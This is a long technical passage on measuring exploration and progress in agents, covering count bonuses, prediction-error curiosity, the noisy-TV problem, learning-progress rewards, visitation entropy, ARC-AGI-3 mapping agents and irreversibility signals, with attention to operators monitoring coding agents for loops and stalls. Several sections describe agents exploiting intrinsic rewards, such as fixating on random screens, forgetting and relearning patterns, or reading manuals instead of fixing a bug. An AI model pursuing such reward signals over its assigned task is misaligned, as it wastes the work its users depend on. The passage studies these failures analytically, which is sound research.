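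The same formula can score a single run if *x* is the embedding of the latest observation and the $\mu_i$ are the embeddings of earlier ones. An agent that keeps rerunning a failing test would then score near zero, while one that opens one irrelevant file after another would score high. The score would detect many loops but miss stalls without repetition.

### Rarity

Counting how often a state has occurred avoids the need for a distance. If *N(s)* is the number of times the agent has been in state *s*, including the present visit, a common bonus is

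$$b(s)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}.$$

The first visit to a state gives a bonus of 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The bonus for the *N*th visit is 1/√*N* because the error in an average of *N* noisy measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. The bonus therefore falls as fast as the agent's uncertainty about what happens in that state.

The table shows the total bonus over the eight steps of each grid run. The start counts as one visit to (0,0), and a step that stays in a cell counts as another arrival there.

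| Run | Counting positions | Counting position, key and screen image together |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sweeper | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Fetcher | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Oscillator | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Screen-watcher | 3.7 | 8.0 |

Oscillator enters only two cells but earns 63% of the maximum. Its share shrinks as the run gets longer. In a world large enough to offer a new cell at every step, alternating between two cells earns about 25% of the maximum over 100 steps and under 3% over 10,000. An operator can therefore catch a short loop earlier by checking the latest bonuses instead of the total. Oscillator earns 0.45 on its eighth step, while Direct earns 1.

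The second column shows that the score can stop reflecting progress, depending on what it counts. If it includes the key, Fetcher rightly gets full credit for its walk back. If it includes everything the agent sees, Screen-watcher also rises from the lowest score to the highest, because every image is new. As with displacement efficiency, accounting for the key properly requires knowledge of the task.

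Exact counts also break down when observations rarely repeat exactly. If a test prints how many milliseconds it took, almost every output is unique, and *N* stays at 1 however often the agent reruns the test. *Pseudo-counts*, as Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues explain in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (2021), replace the table of counts with a model that estimates how probable each observation is. Let *ρ* be the probability of an observation before the model trains on it and *ρ′* the probability just afterwards. A simple counter that had seen the observation *N* times in *n* steps would give *ρ* = *N*/*n* and *ρ′* = (*N*+1)/(*n*+1). Solving for *N* gives the pseudo-count

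$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

If seeing an observation once more barely changes the probability the model assigns to it, the observation is familiar and its pseudo-count is large. Test outputs that differ only in their timings can share a count, provided the model has learnt to ignore timings.

*Random network distillation* (RND) gets a similar effect from two neural networks. One of them, *f\**, has random weights that never change, and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The other, *f̂*, trains to reproduce those numbers, but only on observations the agent has met. The reward is its remaining error:

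$$r(s)=\lVert \hat f(s)-f^{*}(s)\rVert^2$$

The second network learns to match the arbitrary outputs of *f\**, so its error on an observation falls as that observation becomes familiar. RND doesn't predict what will happen next, so a random environment doesn't make its target random. A stream of new images can still keep the error high, because each image is a new input.

### Surprise, and the fall in surprise

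An agent can also train a model to predict the consequences of its actions and treat a large error as a sign that it has found something new. If $\theta_t(s_t,a_t)$ is the model's prediction of the next state, the error is

$$e_t=\lVert \theta_t(s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\rVert .$$

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this as a reward in 1991, according to Bhaskara and Wang's *Curiosity-Critic* (2026). Researchers call agents trained on such rewards *curious*.

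The largest early test, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), trained agents in 54 simulated environments without showing them the score. With the better of two ways of encoding the screen, agents beat random play in 75% of 48 Atari games. Another agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the pattern of remaining bricks gets harder to predict as the game goes on. Losing restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so rewarding prediction error favours staying alive.

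Burda and colleagues suggest that this works because designers arrange games so that new discoveries lead the player forward. Good results in games are therefore weak evidence that prediction error would track progress in an environment that wasn't designed to reward curiosity. Even among games, the curious agent scored worse than random play in a few, such as Ice Hockey.

*Learning progress* is the fall in prediction error. Schmidhuber's version, also from 1991, compares the error on the same transition before and after the model trains on it once:

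$$\ell_t=\lVert \theta_t(s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\rVert-\lVert \theta_{t+1}(s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\rVert$$

Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer later developed the idea of rewarding an agent for reducing its prediction errors over time. The aim is to reward the agent for what it can learn, so it gets little reward for things it has mastered or things nobody can predict.

### The noisy-TV problem

Prediction error fails when part of the environment is random. Suppose each press of Screen-watcher's button shows an image of 200 pixels, each black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and the model then predicts the next image.

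On the first press the model is untrained, and its error is large. With training it learns that each pixel is white half the time, so its best prediction is 0.5 for every pixel. Each pixel's actual value differs from this by 0.5, which makes the error √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07. Further training cannot reduce this error, because earlier images contain no information about the next one. The agent therefore receives as much reward for the ten-thousandth press as for the hundredth.

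When an agent instead walks around a grid where each cell shows its own fixed 200-pixel pattern, its error also starts near 7, but it approaches zero as the model learns the patterns. The random screen eventually gives more reward than anything in the grid, so an agent rewarded for prediction error will learn to stay at the button. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after a television showing static.

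The problem is harder to solve when the agent controls the noise. If a television flickers by itself in the background, the agent can learn to represent only the parts of an observation that help it work out which action it took. These *inverse-dynamics features* tend to leave out the flicker because it doesn't depend on what the agent does. But Screen-watcher's image changes only when the agent presses the button, so a new image shows that the agent pressed it, and the features keep the image along with its noise.

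Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms, where the only reward was for reaching the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal. Agents also trained on prediction error usually learnt to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both inverse-dynamics features and features from a random network, although some agents still learnt to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

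A coding agent encounters many equivalents of the noisy television. Rerunning a test can produce new timings, temporary file names and process numbers. Deterministic output can be surprising too. A cryptographic hash, which turns a file into a short string of characters, is always the same for the same file, but no practical model can predict it. An agent that changes a comment and prints the file's hash gets a surprising observation every time. Burda and colleagues note that a weak model or a hidden part of the state has the same effect as randomness.

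### Separating noise from what can be learnt

One repair is to predict how large the error will be and subtract it. In the method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, the network outputs a prediction and an estimated variance for each part of the next observation. The reward is

$$r_t=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\Big[(s_{t+1,j}-\hat s_{t+1,j})^2-\eta\,\hat\sigma^2_{t+1,j}\Big],$$

where *D* is the number of parts and *η* sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. With *η* = 1, Screen-watcher's images earn nothing once the network has learnt them, because each pixel has a squared error of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25. Mavor-Parker and colleagues tried this in gridworlds of four and six rooms, where one action triggered random changes on a television. Their agent still explored much of the world, while an agent that trained on plain prediction error did not.

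The noise estimate has to be accurate, though. If the network counts something hard to learn as noise, it will subtract too much, and the agent will ignore something it could have learnt.

Azar, Piot and colleagues (2019), in *World Discovery Models*, reward an observation for the help it gives in predicting a later one. Their model predicts an observation *H* steps ahead twice, once without the latest observation and once with it. The reward is the difference between the two losses:

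$$r=L(o_{t+H},\hat p_{\text{without }o_t})-L(o_{t+H},\hat p_{\text{with }o_t})$$

Static on a screen makes both losses large, but seeing one frame doesn't help predict a later one, so the difference between them is close to zero.

This design could suit monitoring a language-model agent, because Schmidhuber's formula needs a model that trains at each step, and the agent's weights usually stay fixed during a run. An operator could instead measure how much adding the latest tool output to the context raises the probability the model assigns to a later output. An exact copy of an earlier output would usually score low, because the context already contains the same text. The method would need access to the model's probabilities and extra computation at every step.

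Another option is to keep a memory of past surprises. In *Beyond Surprise* by Le, Do and colleagues (2024), the agent earns a reward only for prediction errors that a memory network can't reconstruct. They tested this in a three-dimensional maze where the agent could switch to an image of white noise at any time. Finding the target was worth 1. An agent without an intrinsic reward reached an average return of 0.85, and one using RND with the memory reached 0.9. RND without the memory, and a method that rewards disagreement between several models, both did worse than the agent without an intrinsic reward.

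### Older learning-progress rewards against random exploration

Bhaskara and Wang compared old and new rewards in a grid world that isolates the noisy-TV problem. The grid has 30 × 30 cells, each showing 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each cell always shows the same pattern, while in the right half the pattern changes at random on every visit. The agent starts in the random half and takes 35,000 steps. It is then scored on how well its model predicts the fixed patterns.

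Their own reward, Curiosity-Critic, subtracts an estimate of the error that will remain after training:

$$r_t=e_t-\phi(s_t,a_t)$$

A second network, the critic *φ*, learns this estimate from the errors the main model still makes just after each training step. Its task is easier than the main model's because it predicts one number instead of 200 pixels. On the random cells, its estimates came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps, long before the main model had learnt the fixed patterns.

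The table gives averages over five repetitions. "Known noise" is Curiosity-Critic using the true noise level, which no real agent would have, instead of the estimate.

| Reward | Final error on fixed patterns | Share of last 5,000 steps in the fixed half |
|---|---|---|
| Known noise | 1.74 | 95.3% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic, lookup table instead of a network | 1.91 | 32.0% |
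| RND on the cell's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Learning progress over one training step | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| 1/√*N* | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| RND on the pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |

Four of the rewards, including Schmidhuber's learning progress, did worse than moving at random. Random moves are unusually effective here because the grid has no obstacles and the fixed half is next to the start. Bhaskara and Wang expect random moves to do much worse in a maze. The result shows that a learning-progress reward can do harm, but not that it usually does.

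A simple model shows why learning progress over one step is so noisy. Suppose each training step moves the prediction a fraction *α* of the way towards the image just seen. The error on that image falls from *e* to (1 − *α*)*e*, so the measured progress is *αe*, whether or not the image is random. With *α* = 0.01, a random screen whose error stays at about 7 gives measured progress of about 0.07 on every press, while a fixed pattern whose error has already fallen to 1 gives only 0.01. Training on the random screen reduces the error on the image just seen but does not improve the prediction of the next one.

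In this simple model, learning progress is a scaled-down version of prediction error. With the neural network in the experiment, however, learning progress did better than prediction error, ending with an error of 2.94 compared with 7.11. Testing the improved model on a new image from the same screen would remove the false gain but would require another visit.

Time spent in the fixed half doesn't fully explain the ranking. The agent with the 1/√*N* reward spent more of its late steps there than the random walker did, but its error was more than twice as large. Bhaskara and Wang attribute its poor result to the time it kept spending on random cells, but that can't be the only cause. The order of visits may also matter, because the model trains on one observation at a time and can lose old patterns as it learns new ones.

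### Conditional information gain

An agent can waste steps on something learnable if it keeps returning to the same gap in its knowledge. *CIG* (conditional information gain; Joseph, Fechner et al., 2026) rewards each step in a planned sequence only for information that earlier steps in the sequence don't already provide.

The method trains five models that differ only in their random starting weights. Where the agent has little experience, their predictions differ. Given enough data on a random screen, all five learn to predict the same average image, so they agree even though all of them are wrong. The reward for step *t* is

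$$r_t=\log\!\Big(K_{tt}+\sigma^2 d-\mathbf{k}_t^{\top}\tilde K^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t\Big).$$

$K_{tt}$ is the amount of disagreement at step *t*, and $\sigma^2 d$ is an estimate of the noise. The last term is the disagreement that overlaps with earlier steps. The vector $\mathbf{k}_t$ measures how closely the pattern of disagreement at step *t* matches the pattern at each earlier step, and $\tilde K$ contains the same comparisons among the earlier steps, with the noise added to its diagonal.

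With a single earlier step, the last term is $K_{12}^2/(K_{11}+\sigma^2 d)$. Suppose the disagreement is 4 at both steps and the noise is 1. If the two patterns of disagreement are unrelated, $K_{12}$ is 0 and the reward for the second step is log 5, or 1.61. If they are identical, $K_{12}$ is 4 and the reward is log(5 − 16/5) = log 1.8, or 0.59. A reward for disagreement alone would be the same in both cases.

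Joseph and colleagues compared CIG with six other methods on twelve tasks, repeating each task five times. Six tasks were gridworlds where the agent had to open doors, find keys or move obstacles. The other six involved a four-legged robot in a maze or a robot arm with cubes, buttons and drawers. The agents never saw a task reward. The researchers counted how often the agents happened to solve the gridworlds, and how many of the possible places or arrangements they reached in the robot tasks.

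Five of the twelve tasks had a television the agent controlled. In two of the gridworlds, for example, the action for dropping an object changed the floor to random colours. Only two of the seven methods, CIG and Plan2Explore, still solved the noisy gridworlds more than a few times. CIG did better in all three than Plan2Explore, which rewards the models' disagreement at each step separately. Both methods used the same five models, so the gap comes from how they turn disagreement into a reward.

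CIG had the best average score across the twelve tasks. Against each other method, it had an estimated probability above 0.79 of scoring higher on a randomly chosen task. In a clean gridworld with seven rooms in a row, CIG solved the task about ten times as often as Plan2Explore.

CIG was not the best method in every test. In a clean gridworld with hidken keys and blocked doors, APT, which rewards distance from the nearest neighbours, had about twice as many successes. Plan2Explore and RND finished exploring the easiest robot task sooner. On the noisy version of a button puzzle, CIG lost to a method that multiplies two other bonuses, and Joseph and colleagues say they can't explain why. Plan2Explore also did worse when they added noise to the robot maze, so using disagreement between models doesn't fully protect against noise in practice. This fits the poor result for disagreement in Le and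 colleagues' maze.

The clean version of the button puzzle shows most clearly that an agent can be more active without making more progress. A robot arm presses nine buttons, each of which also switches its neighbours, and the board has 512 possible arrangements. CIG and APT reached a similar number of different arrangements, but APT flipped about ten times as many buttons, often returning to arrangements it had already seen. APT would therefore have scored far higher if progress had been measured by counting button presses.

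### An endless supply of learnable trivia

None of these repairs asks whether a fact is worth learning. For a single fact, learning progress is limited. If the error starts at $e_0$ and the agent studies the fact *n* times without forgetting it in between, the rewards add up to

$$(e_0-e_1)+(e_1-e_2)+\dots+(e_{n-1}-e_n)=e_0-e_n,$$

which can never exceed the initial error. An agent that studies one thing will therefore run out of reward. This is a real advantage over prediction error, which a random screen can supply for ever.

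The limit disappears if there is always another fact to learn. Suppose Screen-watcher's television has unlimited numbered channels, each showing its own fixed picture. The agent can learn one channel after another, earning up to about 7 units of learning progress from each new picture, and after a thousand channels it will still be at (0,0). Subtracting noise doesn't help, because the pictures contain none. CIG doesn't help either, because its five models make different predictions about each new channel until they have learnt it.

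The patterns in the fixed half of Bhaskara and Wang's grid are arbitrary, so that half is a finite version of this television. The agent that knew the true noise level spent 95.3% of its last steps there, which was the intended result. But it also means that a better learning-progress signal can make an agent spend more of its time on material that has no use outside the experiment.

An agent can keep earning reward from a finite set of patterns if it forgets and relearns them. Bhaskara and Wang point out that both of Schmidhuber's rewards depend only on the current transition, so they don't penalise a model for getting worse at something it learnt earlier. An agent could learn one set of patterns, lose it while learning another, and then earn the same reward again by relearning the first. Curiosity-Critic's formula allows this too, because the error on a forgotten pattern is again above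 the level the critic predicts.

For a coding agent, the unlimited channels could be documentation. Suppose the agent fixing the date-handling bug reads the manual for one installed package after another. Each manual teaches it names and conventions that make the next page easier to predict, so it makes real learning progress, and it could continue for hours without working on the bug. Some of that reading might turn out to be useful, but the signal doesn't identify which part.

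Measures of novelty, surprise and learning also miss progress that an agent makes by doing what it already knows how to do. If it recognises a bug at once, changes one line and sees the test pass as expected, the run contains little of any of the three. Progress in repetitive work is even harder to detect this way. An agent that correctly formats 500 spreadsheet cells in the same way may learn something from the first few, but it makes progress with every cell.

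## How widely an agent visits the available states

Count bonuses and prediction errors score an agent one step at a time. Coverage measures score a whole run by the states it visited. The simplest is the number of distinct states. The *revisit rate* is the share of steps that end in a state the agent has already visited. Neither shows how evenly the agent divided its time, which is what *visitation entropy* measures. If an agent spent a fraction $p_i$ of its run in state *i*, its visitation entropy in bits is

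$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i .$$

An agent that never leaves one state scores 0 bits, and one that divides its time equally among *n* states scores $\log_2 n$ bits. For example, an equal split among eight states scores 3 bits.

### The five grid runs

Each grid run has nine recorded positions, the start and one after each step. Oscillator is at (0,0) in five of them and at (1,0) in four, so its entropy is

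$$\tfrac{5}{9}\log_2\tfrac{9}{5}+\tfrac{4}{9}\log_2\tfrac{9}{4}=0.99 .$$

| Run | Distinct cells | Revisit rate | Entropy of positions | Entropy of position, key and image together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 9 | 0% | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Sweeper | 9 | 0% | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Fetcher | 5 | 50% | 2.28 | 3.17 |
| Oscillator | 2 | 88% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Screen-watcher | 1 | 100% | 0 | 3.17 |

As with count bonuses, the result depends on what counts as a state. Recording the key gives Fetcher the maximum entropy, and recording the image does the same for Screen-watcher. For a language-model agent, counting the whole context as the state gives every run the highest possible entropy until the context window is full. If the state is only the name of the last tool, an agent that reads thirty different files scores 0. A sensible choice records more than the tool name but less than the whole context.

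Entropy can separate runs that the simpler measures can't. An agent that walks to (4,0) and then stands still for four steps visits the same five cells as Fetcher and has the same revisit rate, but its entropy is 1.88 bits instead of 2.28. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, prove how far such runs can differ. If *D* of a run's *L* observations are repeats, then

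$$\log_2 L-\frac{D+1}{L}\log_2(D+1)\;\le\;H\;\le\;\log_2(L-D).$$

With nine observations and four repeats, the limits are 1.88 and 2.32.

Entropy is worse at exposing long loops. If an agent circles the edge of the 5×5 grid forever, it splits its time among 16 cells. Its entropy settles at 4 bits, not far below the grid's maximum of 4.64, while its revisit rate climbs towards 100%. Returning to a rarely visited state can even raise entropy. If an agent has nine records in one cell and one in another, returning to the second raises its entropy from 0.47 to 0.68 bits.

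### Maximum-entropy exploration

Visitation entropy can also describe a policy, based on the average share of time the policy spends in each state. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) asked in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* what an agent could usefully learn without any reward. One answer they study is a policy that spreads its time over the states as evenly as the environment allows.

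Their method builds up a collection of policies. It estimates how often the current collection visits each state, then gives higher rewards to states visited less often. For plain entropy, the reward is $-\log_2 p$ plus a constant, where *p* is the fraction of time spent in the state. Leaving out the constant, a state visited half the time has a reward of 1 bit, and one visited a thousandth of the time has a reward of about 10 bits. The method trains a new policy on these rewards, adds it to the collection with a small weight, and repeats with new estimates.

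At the start of a run, the agent picks one policy from the collection at random and follows it throughout. It would visit different states if it picked again at every step. Suppose one policy always moves right on a grid and another always moves up. Over many runs, an agent that picks only at the start covers two edges of the grid, while an agent that picks at every step mostly wanders through the middle.

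Hazan and colleagues proved that the collection's entropy gets arbitrarily close to the highest any policy can reach if the training and the estimates are accurate enough. They tested a variant that favours even coverage more strongly, using a car in a valley, a pendulum and a simulated four-legged robot. Entropy rose steadily in all three. The experiments didn't test whether the coverage helped with any later task.

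Counting visited states quickly becomes impractical, as it does for the robot, whose state consists of 29 numbers. The researchers kept its two location coordinates, reduced the other 27 numbers to five random combinations, and divided the result into 16² × 15⁵, or about 194 million, cells. Each check of the robot's behaviour lasted 100,000 steps, so it could reach at most 0.05% of them. By keeping the location intact, the researchers also treated where the robot goes as more important than how it holds its legs.

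Nearest-neighbour estimates avoid dividing the space into cells. They measure the distance $r_i$ from each recorded state to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other recorded states, and estimate entropy as

$$\hat H=c+\frac{d}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 r_i ,$$

where *N* is the number of states, *d* is the number of dimensions, and *c* depends only on *N*, *d* and *k*. Crowded states have close neighbours and give a low estimate. Doubling every distance adds *d* bits. APT, one of the methods that Joseph and colleagues compared with CIG, rewards agents on this principle. The estimate depends on a meaningful distance between states, so for text or images it inherits the problems of the embedding. A stream of random images will usually score high, because the images are far apart.

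### Occupying paths

A policy can also be scored by the variety of paths it may take, instead of the states it visits. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents act to keep as many future paths of actions and states in use as possible. They argue that only one measure of this "occupancy" makes sense, given four conditions:

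1. The gain from a transition, meaning an action and the state that follows, depends only on its probability *p*. Call the gain *C(p)*.
2. Less probable transitions give larger gains.
3. *C* is smooth, in the sense that its slope changes continuously.
4. Gains add up. The expected gain from a two-step path is the expected gain from the first step plus the expected gain from the second.

The proof uses two simple cases. When two steps are both certain, the fourth condition gives *C*(1) = *C*(1) + *C*(1), so *C*(1) = 0. Now suppose that an agent continues with probability *t* and otherwise stops for good, and that if it continues, it lands in one of *n* states with equal probability. The fourth condition then reduces to

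$$C(t/n)=C(t)+C(1/n).$$

Gains therefore add where probabilities multiply. Differentiating with respect to *t*, and using the third condition, shows that $t\,C'(t)$ is the same for every *t*. Calling this constant −*k* and integrating gives

$$C(p)=-k\ln p ,$$

and the second condition makes *k* positive. The average of this gain over all transitions is their entropy. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and transition probabilities that depend only on the present state and stay fixed over time.

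The result is hard to dispute given the conditions, but the first condition prevents the gain from measuring progress. If the gain depends only on probability, a useful transition and a useless one of equal probability must count the same. A transition also counts as much the hundredth time as the first. An agent that chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin gains 1 bit per step, even if it only ever moves between two cells.

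The grid agents show how this measure differs from visitation entropy. If the agents follow fixed rules, each of their actions has probability 1 and earns nothing, so Direct, Sweeper, Fetcher and Oscillator all score 0. Screen-watcher scores 1,600 bits because each of its images has 200 random pixels and earns 200 bits. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give actions and states separate weights, and setting the weight on states to zero removes the reward for random images. Screen-watcher then also scores 0, and the measure no longer distinguishes any of the five agents.

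In simulations by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, agents behaved purposefully because they could run out of options. An agent in a world of four rooms lost energy with every step, regained it at food sources, and could never move again if its energy reached zero. The agent that maximised path entropy went straight to food when its energy was low and otherwise roamed through all four rooms. An agent rewarded for food mostly stayed near one source, and a random walker starved before it had explored much. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that in open space with no such dangers, the best policy under their measure is a random walk.

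### Mapping games that have no instructions

Coverage is most useful when nobody has told the agent what to do, and the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark deliberately creates this situation. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's account of the benchmark, describes it as a set of small games with no instructions and no stated goal. On each turn the agent sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and presses a key or clicks on a cell. It has to work out both the rules and what counts as winning.

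*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an agent for the ARC-AGI-3 preview that learns nothing and relies on a map of the frames it has visited. It splits each frame into patches of a single colour, hides whatever looks like a status bar, and computes a short fingerprint of the rest. Each fingerprint becomes a point on the map, and each action the agent has tried becomes an arrow to the frame that followed.

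The agent uses the map to choose its next action. If the current frame has untested actions, the agent tries one at random. Otherwise, it takes the shortest known route to a frame that has some. Games played by clicking have 4,096 cells to click on, so the agent treats each patch as one target and sorts the patches into five groups by size, shape and colour. It moves on to a less promising group only when it can't reach any untested action in the better ones.

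The table shows how many levels three agents completed when each had about 4,000 actions per game. The language-model agent used GPT-4.1 to write code that played the games.

| Agent | Three public games | Three private games |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 writing code | not reported | 5 |
| Map of visited frames | 9 | 10 |

In full eight-hour runs, the mapping agent completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels. Part of its advantage comes from using the patches to choose where to click. Adding them to random play, without a map, was enough to complete seven levels in two of the public games.

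The status bar shows how many steps remain before the level restarts, so it changes even when the rest of the frame doesn't. An agent that included it in the state would count many revisited states as new. Yet the counter is part of the true state, because the level restarts when it reaches zero. Hiding it works as long as the restart is the only thing it affects. The opposite problem arises in the last level of one game. *Memento 3* (2026) describes fog there that hides everything outside the agent's local view. Two different states can then produce the same frame, and the map merges them.

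A bookkeeping error also sent the mapping agent into a loop. In the version submitted to the official contest, actions that restarted a level stayed marked as untested. When such an action was the nearest untested one, the agent went to it, restarted the level, and went to it again. This version completed 12 private levels instead of 16, though it came third.

### Skilled agents can visit less

The main objection to coverage is that a wide-ranging run may be a purposeful search or erratic behaviour. Shuffling the order of a run's records leaves the number of distinct states, the revisit rate and the visitation entropy unchanged. A coding agent that follows an error through ten files therefore scores the same as one that opens the same ten at random. Random behaviour can also score higher than purposeful search. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), weaker models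 tended to have higher visitation entropy on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

Skilled agents also need to visit fewer states. A programmer who recognises a bug opens one file, while a beginner may open thirty. The full version of ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, builds this into its scoring. As *Schema* (2026) sets out, the credit for a completed level is

$$\min\!\big(1.15,\;(h/a)^2\big),$$

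where *h* is the number of actions in a human baseline and *a* is the agent's number. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human keeps 25% of the credit. One that takes 4,000 where the human took 50 keeps less than 0.02%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) concludes that the scoring strongly favours planning over trial and error.

Scores on the full benchmark have risen quickly. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the best verified score of a frontier model rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in December with a special test setup.

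Some of the strongest systems keep a record of rules rather than a map of frames. Zeng and colleagues' harness has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. It scored about 99% on the public games. The agent in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) tests guesses about the rules with short batches of actions, and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. With a rule such as "clicking a red patch turns its row blue", an agent can predict what will happen in thousands of frames it has never seen and skip most of them, but a coverage measure doesn't count this knowledge as progress.

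Success on the public games is weak evidence of good exploration. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) classifies all 25 as reachable by strategies without intelligent exploration.

### Coverage while the environment is unknown

Defenders of coverage can reply that it is informative early in a run, before the agent knows its surroundings. Suppose an agent is looking for a knife that is equally likely to be in any of ten cupboards. Once it has checked *m* different cupboards, the probability of having found the knife is *m*/10. The number of different cupboards checked is therefore an exact measure of progress during the search. An agent that never repeats a cupboard is certain to find the knife within ten checks, while one that picks cupboards at random, with repeats allowed, finds it 65% of the time.

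Dupty and colleagues studied searches of this kind in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, where an agent may have to find a knife, clean it and put it away. They trained two copies of a small language model for 100 steps. The only difference was that one copy lost a little reward whenever an observation repeated an earlier one from the same run. The table compares the two copies on 128 runs in rooms not seen in training.

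| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps whose observation repeats an earlier one | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Moves to a place already visited | 68.7% | 42.3% |
| Distinct places visited per run | 4.87 | 6.88 |
| Runs in which the agent found the object | 64.8% | 85.9% |

The model with the penalty also succeeded considerably more often. Its exploration widened early in training, and its lead in success appeared only after the first 50 steps, as one would expect if wider exploration helped. Coverage may not explain the whole gain, because the penalty also taught the model to repeat failed actions less often, with repeats falling from about ten per run to five.

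The relationship weakens once the search is over. An agent that has found the knife should carry it to the sink, and opening more cupboards only delays it. Dupty and colleagues did not reward entropy directly, because an agent that seeks variety for its own sake can drift away from its task. When their fully trained agent failed, it typically kept reaching new states until it ran out of steps, so its low revisit rate would have wrongly suggested progress. A rival agent's failed runs consisted mostly of returns to states it had already visited.

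An operator can plot the number of distinct states visited against the number of steps and watch for the curve to flatten. While the agent is still searching, a flat curve is a good reason to suspect a stall. Later, it may only mean that the agent has found what it needs and started to use it. The curve looks the same in both cases, so the operator can't tell them apart without knowing what the agent was looking for.

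## Changes that cannot be undone

An agent that has found a knife and carries it to the sink visits few new places, so measures of coverage barely increase. But it makes a lasting change, as does fixing a bug or booking a flight. A progress signal can be based on changes like these, which random activity would be unlikely to reverse. Chess has used such a signal for centuries in the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, neither of which can be undone by later moves.

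### Two chess rules

In chess, a player may claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. Two positions count as the same only if the same player is about to move and the players have the same rights to castle and to capture en passant, which depend on earlier moves. A single repeat would prove that a closed, deterministic system is looping, but chess players can choose differently next time.

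Chess players can shuffle their pieces for hours without repeating a position, so the fifty-move rule lets a player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Pawns never move backwards and captured pieces never return, so after either kind of move no earlier position can recur.

A game can contain at most 126 such moves, because each of the sixteen pawns can move at most six times and the players can capture at most 30 pieces. A player can therefore delay a claim with pointless pawn moves, but not indefinitely. The count restarts even after a pawn move that loses the game.

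The rule gives false alarms because winning some endgames requires more than fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. Computers have found many of these by working backwards from checkmate and recording how many moves each position needs. The longest case known by 2008, queen and knight against rook, bishop and knight, needed 517 moves to reach a capture or exchange that led to a simpler win. After fifty perfect moves, the winning player has 467 left, but the opponent can claim a draw. At the 2024 World Rapid Championship, Hikaru Nakamura was one move from checkmate when Alexander Donchenko successfully claimed a draw under the rule.

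From 1928, FIDE, the international chess federation, allowed moves beyond the limit in endgames known to need them. In 1989 it set a limit of 75 moves for a list of such endgames, and in 1992 it abolished the exceptions. In correspondence chess, players can instead settle positions with seven or fewer pieces by consulting the computers' tables, which give the exact distance to a known goal rather than a rough sign of progress.

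### Learning the arrow of time

In chess, everyone knows which moves are irreversible. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, showed how a program can learn this from recorded runs. They train a function *h* that gives each state a number, and choose it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(s_{t+1})-h(s_t)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h(s_{t+1})-h(s_t))^2\big].$$

The first term favours functions that rise from one step to the next. The second penalises every change, up or down, which stops the function's values from growing without limit, and *λ* sets the weight of this penalty. Both terms are averages over the steps of a reference policy, usually one that acts at random.

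To see what this does, take two neighbouring states on their own. Suppose a fraction *q* of the moves between them go forwards and the rest go back. If *h* is higher by Δ in the second state, these moves contribute (2*q* − 1)Δ − *λ*Δ² on average, which is largest when

$$\Delta=\frac{2q-1}{2\lambda}.$$

With *λ* = ½, the difference is 0 if the random policy goes back as often as it goes forwards, 0.5 if three quarters of its moves go forwards, and 1 if it never goes back.

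The changes in *h* over a run add up to its final value minus its initial value, so an agent that ends a run in exactly the state it started in scores 0, however long it took. Of the five grid runs, only Fetcher's would score above 0, provided the random runs start in every cell equally often and the agent can't drop the key. This is because a random walker crosses between neighbouring cells equally often in both directions, but never puts the key back.

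Rahaman and colleagues tested the method in a 7×7 world where each cell had an even chance of holding a vase, which broke and disappeared if the agent entered the cell. They trained *h* on 4,096 random runs of 128 steps. *h* stayed level while the agent moved about and jumped by a similar amount whenever a vase broke, so it in effect counted broken vases. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, *h* jumped when the agent pushed a box against a wall.

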